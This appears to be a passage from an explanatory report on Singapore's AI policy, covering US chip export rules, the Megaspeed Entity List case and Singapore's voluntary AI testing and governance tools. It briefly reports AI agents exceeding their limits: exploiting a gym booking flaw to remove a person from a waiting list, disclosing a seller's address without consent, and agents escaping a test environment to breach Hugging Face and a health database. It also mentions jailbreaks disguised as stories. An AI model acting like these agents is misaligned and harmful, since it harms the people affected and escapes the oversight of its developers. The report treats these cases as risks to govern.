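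The other main restriction requires suppliers to get a licence if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, a small installation by current standards. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks TikTok videos, but a ByteDance language model would not qualify.

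For Singapore, the exemption for American companies may matter as much as the licence. AWS and Microsoft can keep bringing in chips for their own data centres, while a local company, or the National Supercomputing Centre for ASPIRE 2B, has to apply for a licence. The rule's effect on the August winners is less clear. Digital Realty and Equinix are American, but they mostly rent space to tenants who install their own servers, so a Singaporean tenant may still need a licence. The rule makes renting from an American cloud company easier than owning chips. Companies can't avoid it by building in neighbouring countries. Developers built heavily in the Malaysian state of Johor during and after Singapore's pause, but exports to Malaysia now need the same licence.

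### Megaspeed

The rule followed weeks of attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that rented out Nvidia chips. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) cites Bloomberg figures showing that the company's affiliates had imported at least US$4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating whether restricted chips went to China. The bureau's summary of the rule cites a general risk of diversion and does not name Megaspeed, but the timing suggests the case at least made action more urgent.

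Official findings so far do not confirm the accusation. Singapore's police and customs service began investigating several companies in February 2025 over possible false declarations in server purchases. The police found insufficient evidence that a former Megaspeed executive had committed offences relating to the company, but they gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information and barred her from returning to Singapore. In June 2025 Singapore let American officials inspect goods and documents at Megaspeed.

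On 23 November 2026 the bureau put Megaspeed and six related firms on its Entity List, so American suppliers need a licence to deal with them and will probably not get one. The bureau cited a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion but did not state that any diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. Megaspeed says it did "lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), and has hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance. Both countries' investigations were still open in late November.

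### What Singapore can negotiate

The day after the announcement, Prime Minister Wong said he expected Singapore to lose some transshipment trade but thought the loss manageable. He was more concerned about chips that companies use in Singapore, and offered to help with American checks on those companies. He said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against businesses that use Singapore to evade them. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, met the head of the American bureau on 17 November, and they agreed to follow up on "practical arrangements" for continued access.

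Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, according to *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026).

By 1 December the two governments had announced no agreement. Four days earlier, Deputy Prime Minister Gan could not confirm whether Nvidia had stopped shipping servers to Singapore, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). The Americans had become friendlier. *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, praised Singapore's cooperation and promised that "trustworthy entities" would keep their access. But Singapore has to persuade several parts of the US government. The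 Commerce Department issues licences, and the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Optimists about Singapore's position can point out that the country is unusually easy to inspect, because few chips stay there and the EDB and IMDA have chosen the operators of nearly all the new data centres since 2019. The two agencies could require chip records and customer checks from the next operators they choose, which would answer Helberg's concern about who uses a data centre from abroad. American companies with billions invested in Singapore also have reason to want the arrangement to work.

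Singapore had opened Megaspeed to American inspectors 17 months before the rule, but Washington still listed it with four countries that it considers risky. American policy also changes quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the system. Singapore can probably negotiate faster licences for particular buyers, but it cannot prevent another rule, and it has no other supplier of comparable chips at that scale.

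Singapore may have to give up Chinese business to get better terms. It awarded part of its scarce data-centre capacity to a ByteDance consortium in 2023, when serving both American and Chinese companies was an ordinary part of being a hub. Under the new rule, a data centre that rents more than about 760 H100s to a Chinese company needs American permission, even if it is in Singapore and Singapore's agencies approved it.

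## How does Singapore govern AI safety without a general AI law?

Most of what Singapore asks of companies that use AI is voluntary. The government publishes guidance and free testing software, leaves oversight of AI in banks and hospitals to those sectors' regulators, and applies older laws where they fit. The EU, by contrast, has a single law, the AI Act, that covers AI in every sector.

### Guidance, regulators and older laws

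IMDA and the privacy regulator, which is part of IMDA, published the Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and revised it in 2020. The framework advises companies to put named people in charge of AI, look after the data, explain the system to customers, and match human supervision to the possible harm. For example, an online shop can let a program recommend shoes unsupervised, but a doctor should make the final diagnosis. A 2024 framework for generative AI added advice for model developers on matters such as reporting incidents and labelling AI-made content.

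The newest framework, from January 2026, covers AI agents and also applies to companies that buy their agents from someone else, according to Marketing-Interactive's *IMDA sets guardrails for agentic AI with new framework*. In a written reply to parliament in May, MDDI (2026) summarised the main advice: a person should review any high-stakes or irreversible action before the agent takes it, and users should know from the start that they are dealing with an agent. Companies are not legally required to follow any of these frameworks.

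Banks have less freedom. MAS issued 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*. In October 2026 it issued detailed guidelines for every financial institution and every kind of AI. Boards must oversee the risks, and banks must manage the risks of AI from outside suppliers as well as their own. Some of the expectations apply from October 2027 and the rest from October 2028, according to Tan (2026) in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Departing from a MAS guideline is not an offence, but MAS licenses and inspects banks and can count poor compliance against them when assessing their risk, so few banks treat such guidelines as optional.

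Health has a similar mix of guidelines and law. The health ministry and the Health Sciences Authority updated their AI guidelines in 2026. The authority already has legal power over software that diagnoses or treats patients, because it regulates such software as a medical device.

Some general laws also apply to AI. MDDI (2025) listed data protection, workplace fairness and broadcasting laws in a reply to parliament. In July 2026, MDDI (2026) added the Online Criminal Harms Act, which the police can use to disrupt AI-enabled scams. The workplace fairness law, which is not yet in force, will require fair hiring whether a manager or a program screens the applicants. The new Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act provides for a commission to deal with harms such as AI-enabled harassment, according to Conventus Law.

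The election law is the clearest case of parliament writing a rule for AI itself. Since 2024 it has been illegal during an election to publish online advertising with realistic footage that falsely shows a candidate saying or doing something. The ban covers older editing methods as well as AI. Parliament passed it about five weeks after the government introduced the bill, so the government does not keep to its usual preference for trying guidance first when ministers see an urgent threat.

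### How AI Verify works

IMDA released AI Verify, a testing framework and toolkit, as a pilot in 2022 and made the software open source in 2023. Companies run the toolkit on their own computers, so they don't have to send their models or data elsewhere. The framework covers 11 principles: transparency, explainability, repeatability, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and inclusive growth together with the wellbeing of society and the environment.

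Most of the work consists of process checks. For each principle, the company goes through a list of good practices, records whether it follows each one, and points to evidence such as a policy document or a log. Under human oversight, for instance, it might have to show that staff can override the system and have been trained to do so. These checks can reveal that nobody is responsible for a model, but they depend on the company answering honestly.

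The original toolkit runs technical tests for only three of the principles, and only on conventional models that sort cases into categories or predict a number. The company supplies the model and a set of test cases with known correct answers.

For fairness, the software compares error rates between groups. Suppose a bank tests a loan model on past customers who all repaid, 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the model would have rejected 80 of the men and 150 of the women:

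*false rejection rate = good borrowers rejected ÷ all good borrowers*

The rate is 8 per cent for men and 15 per cent for women. The bank also has to choose which error matters. If one group defaults more often, a model that makes any errors generally cannot have the same false rejection rate, false approval rate and reliability of approvals for both groups at once. A company could therefore pick the measure on which its model looks best.

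The explainability test estimates how much each input, such as income or postcode, contributed to the model's predictions. If postcode contributed heavily, the bank might ask whether the model is using it as a stand-in for something else. The robustness test alters the inputs slightly, for example by blurring an image, and measures how much accuracy falls.

AI Verify then puts the results and the company's answers into a report, which the company can show to customers or keep private. The report has no pass mark. In the loan example, it would show the gap of 7 percentage points but not whether that gap is too large, and IMDA does not certify tested systems as safe or free of bias. This is defensible, since an error that is acceptable in a film recommendation would be unacceptable in a cancer screening. But customers learn very little from the phrase "tested with AI Verify" unless they read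 the report.

### Testing chatbots and agents

The three technical tests do not work well on a chatbot, which can answer the same question in many ways. IMDA has since extended the framework to generative AI. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that IMDA owns, develops newer tools with its members. The foundation opened in 2023 and had more than 250 corporate members by May 2026.

Project Moonshot, one of the Foundation's tools, tests language models in two ways. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method, which a company can use to compare models or check whether an update has made one worse. In red teaming, testers try to make the model misbehave, for example by disguising a forbidden request as a story, and Moonshot can generate many such attempts automatically. The Foundation's work also contributed to a Starter Kit, finalised by IMDA in 2026, for testing whole applications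 instead of the models inside them. The draft kit covered four common problems: invented facts, undesirable content, leaks of confidential data and malicious prompts.

In the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, independent firms test applications that companies are using or about to use. "Assurance" means checking a system to show others that it behaves as claimed. The Sandbox grew out of a 2025 pilot in which the Foundation matched 17 organisations with 16 testing firms.

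Tookitaki, a Singapore company that sells anti-money-laundering software, was one of them. When a bank's systems flag a suspicious payment, Tookitaki's language model writes a summary for the investigator. If the summary leaves out a transfer or invents an innocent explanation, the investigator could close a case that should stay open. Resaro, a Singapore testing firm, checked the summaries against the alert data in about 400 test cases, and Tookitaki has since advertised accuracy above 96 per cent. If that means up to four flawed summaries in every hundred, a bank with 5,000 alerts a month could get up to 200 of them. Whether this is good enough depends on how bad the flaws are, how often human investigators make similar ones, and whether anyone still reads the original records, none of which the accuracy figure measures.

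In the pilot, companies seldom had suitable test data, so testers often had to create it. Testers who checked only the final answer could miss a fault at an earlier step. Many used another language model to grade the answers, which is fast and cheap, but they needed people to check its grading.

By May 2026 the Sandbox had tested 30 applications in 14 sectors. These tests are enough to learn from, but they cover a tiny share of the AI in use, and companies that volunteer for outside testing are probably more careful than most.

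In October IMDA issued another Starter Kit, this one for AI agents. Its chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, described an agent that exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system to knock another person off a waiting list, and one that gave a seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a visit without telling the seller. An agent can do harm while completing its task perfectly, so testers following the kit examine every action as well as the result. They identify risks, design tests, analyse results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting after launch, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026).

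### Assurance as an industry

Singapore also hopes to sell AI testing as a service. In the May update, the government said it wanted the country to become a regional hub for AI testing and assurance. The plan is to set a standard, train specialists, attract firms and serve the region, as the EDB might do for any other professional service. Singapore is helping to write what would be the first international standard for testing generative AI, and firms that already work to a standard have an advantage when foreign customers adopt it. As chair of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in 2027, Singapore also plans to promote common testing tools for agents.

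The Foundation began accrediting testers in October. The first five are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Accreditation lasts a year and covers particular skills, so a firm accredited to test chatbots does not automatically qualify to test anything else. Accreditation helps a hospital that doesn't know how to choose a tester.

AI testers in Singapore have to persuade customers to pay for something nobody requires, and those customers may be hoping for a favourable result. Financial auditing, by contrast, is a big business partly because company law forces firms to have their accounts audited. MAS's guidelines should bring the testers some work from banks, and foreign laws may bring more. But if Singapore wants a large assurance industry, it has a commercial reason to make some testing compulsory, which is hard to reconcile with the view that binding rules hold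 the industry back.

### Work on advanced AI

AI safety includes faults in ordinary applications and severe risks from the most advanced models. Researchers worry that these models might break into networks on their own, escape their developers' control or help someone build a weapon.

In 2024 the government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI Safety Institute. The institute has mostly worked with counterparts abroad. In 2025 it led a joint test of two open models in ten languages, including Cantonese and Telugu. The models' safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English and weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around them. This work is valuable for a country with four official languages, though it tests models' safeguards more than their dangerous abilities.

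Severe risks received more attention at a scientific meeting that Singapore organised in April 2025. More than 100 specialists from 11 countries, including the United States and China, drew up the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which sorts the open problems into assessing risks, building systems that are trustworthy from the start, and keeping control of systems already in use. The priorities include measuring dangerous capabilities and making sure that people can still intervene when an AI system misbehaves. The *Singapore Consensus* looks for problems on which even rivals could cooperate, much as competing aircraft makers share safety information.

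Over 100 people from 12 countries attended a second meeting in May 2026, which covered newer developments such as agents. Its supporters were the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has called for a pause in advanced AI development; the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies; and Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing. Few governments could get all three to back the same event. The *Consensus* is still a list of research topics, and it doesn't require anyone to fund the research or to hold back a model until it is done.

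Most of Singapore's practical tools for governing AI therefore deal with applications. AI Verify, the Starter Kits, the Sandbox and the sector guidelines are mainly for companies that use AI. Singapore's work on severe risks consists of the institute's evaluations, some research funding and a lot of diplomacy. This emphasis on applications fits the strategy of using models that foreign companies build.

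Two breaches in 2026 showed the weakness of that division. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. In September Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached a national health database in June (Chee, 2026, *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach*). No bank or hospital could have prevented these breaches by testing its own chatbot. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, said in October that no Singapore agency had reported a cyberattack by an unsupervised agent, but Australia was breached even though, like Singapore, it does not lead in building advanced models.

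Singapore has responded mainly through foreign policy and cyberdefence. In September it joined the European Union and 19 other countries in calling for stronger safeguards on the most advanced models. Foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the United Nations that countries need common rules, testing standards and perhaps a new institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). Singapore and several other governments have also approached the leading developers about being more open and cooperating against future threats. The home affairs minister's account is in AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026). At home, IMDA has set up a taskforce of more than 20 specialists to help telecoms and media companies withstand AI-enabled attacks. It is expected to publish practical guidelines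 in the first half of 2027.

### Can the promoter also be the referee?

AI Verify is voluntary, so a company can skip it, or run it and keep the report private. In February 2026, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot Grok, the MP Cai Yinzhou asked whether Singapore would make content filters and watermarks compulsory, and how it would audit models for compliance with its framework. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing, which was true, but Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok without waiting for them.

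IMDA is also in an awkward position because it helps the digital industry grow, regulates parts of it, writes the AI frameworks and owns the Foundation that accredits testers. The Foundation's leading members at launch included Google, Microsoft, IBM and Aicadium, an AI company founded by Temasek, and these members helped set its direction. Such close ties fit the "embedded" half of Peter Evans's concept of embedded autonomy. The "autonomy" half is harder to see, because IMDA has no binding AI rules to enforce against the companies it is trying to attract.

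The same agency can both promote and regulate an industry. MAS develops Singapore as a financial centre and also supervises it, and in 2025 it fined nine financial institutions a total of S$27.45 million for failures connected with a large money-laundering case. But MAS can withdraw licences, send inspectors and impose fines, while IMDA has none of these powers over AI in general.

The state also uses AI heavily, and Singapore's data protection law exempts public agencies, which follow separate legislation and internal rules. The government's technology agency, GovTech, has built software called Litmus to test public-sector AI before launch, and Sentinel to keep it within limits afterwards. It is also developing an internal register of the government's AI agents and the officers responsible for them. These precautions are sensible, but they rely on the government to check itself, and Garry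 Rodan found that outside checks in Singapore were weak.

Officials say they want to test rules before making them law. MDDI told parliament in July that sector guidelines may start without a duty to comply, and that regulators learn from them when considering later policy. Experience in finance partly supports this argument, as MAS moved from broad principles to detailed expectations that its supervisors can press firms to meet. But that took eight years, it will be another two before all the expectations apply, and AI agents are spreading much faster than that.

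They also reply that a market of six million people cannot dictate terms to foreign developers. An American company that disliked a Singapore law on model design could withhold the model, and Singapore would lose more than the company. This argument is persuasive for rules on how models are designed, but much less so for rules on how they are used. A hospital cannot move to another country to avoid a testing rule, and a bank will not give up its Singapore licence over one. Parliament could require outside tests for a short list of high-risk uses without telling OpenAI or Google how to train their models.

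### Towards firmer rules

The government has been moving slowly in that direction. In the May update it promised to assess "the need for horizontal AI legislation" while keeping its approach "practical and calibrated". Opposition MP Sylvia Lim had asked that month what would lead the government to turn the framework for agents into enforceable standards, and the ministry did not say. In July another MP, Alex Yeo, asked what thresholds would justify regulation and whether a human would have to oversee automated decisions such as hiring. The ministry said it would consider how companies deploy the technology, what harm it could cause and whether existing measures work. It gave no thresholds and did not commit itself on human oversight.

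Teo went further in a September post comparing AI with civil aviation. She wrote that passengers trust aircraft because of hundreds or thousands of standards and regulations, and that AI will need "similar set-ups" in time. AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026) reports that she also said the safeguards would take more research and testing, and that Singapore would build them as it adopts AI.

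The comparison with aviation sets a high standard. An airline needs a licence to fly, must report serious incidents and must let independent investigators examine them. Singapore has no equivalent requirements for AI in general. Aviation also offers a lesson about regulators that promote the industry they oversee. After a crash in Florida killed 110 people in 1996, the US Congress removed the promotion of air travel from its safety regulator's duties. Singapore's aviation authority still both promotes and regulates the industry, but it enforces binding international standards.

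In October Teo said the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses as AI grows more autonomous, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). The next day her colleague Tan Kiat How told parliament that existing rules apply to AI agents and that officials were reviewing how to strengthen them (Tan, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, 2026). In November the ministry considered a proposal for a national register that would let anyone check whose agent they were dealing with and what it was allowed to do. Jasmin Lau, another minister of state, supported the aim but said the government would first build on industry standards and then assess whether it needed a register, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). MAS is developing a system to verify an agent's identity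 and authority before a payment goes through and to keep a record that auditors can inspect.

As of early December 2026, the government had not introduced a general AI bill. Binding rules for particular high-risk uses look more likely than a single law on the European model, because ministers repeatedly point to the harm specific uses can do and to the regulators who already know each sector. Banks have the firmest timetable, with the first MAS expectations due in October 2027.
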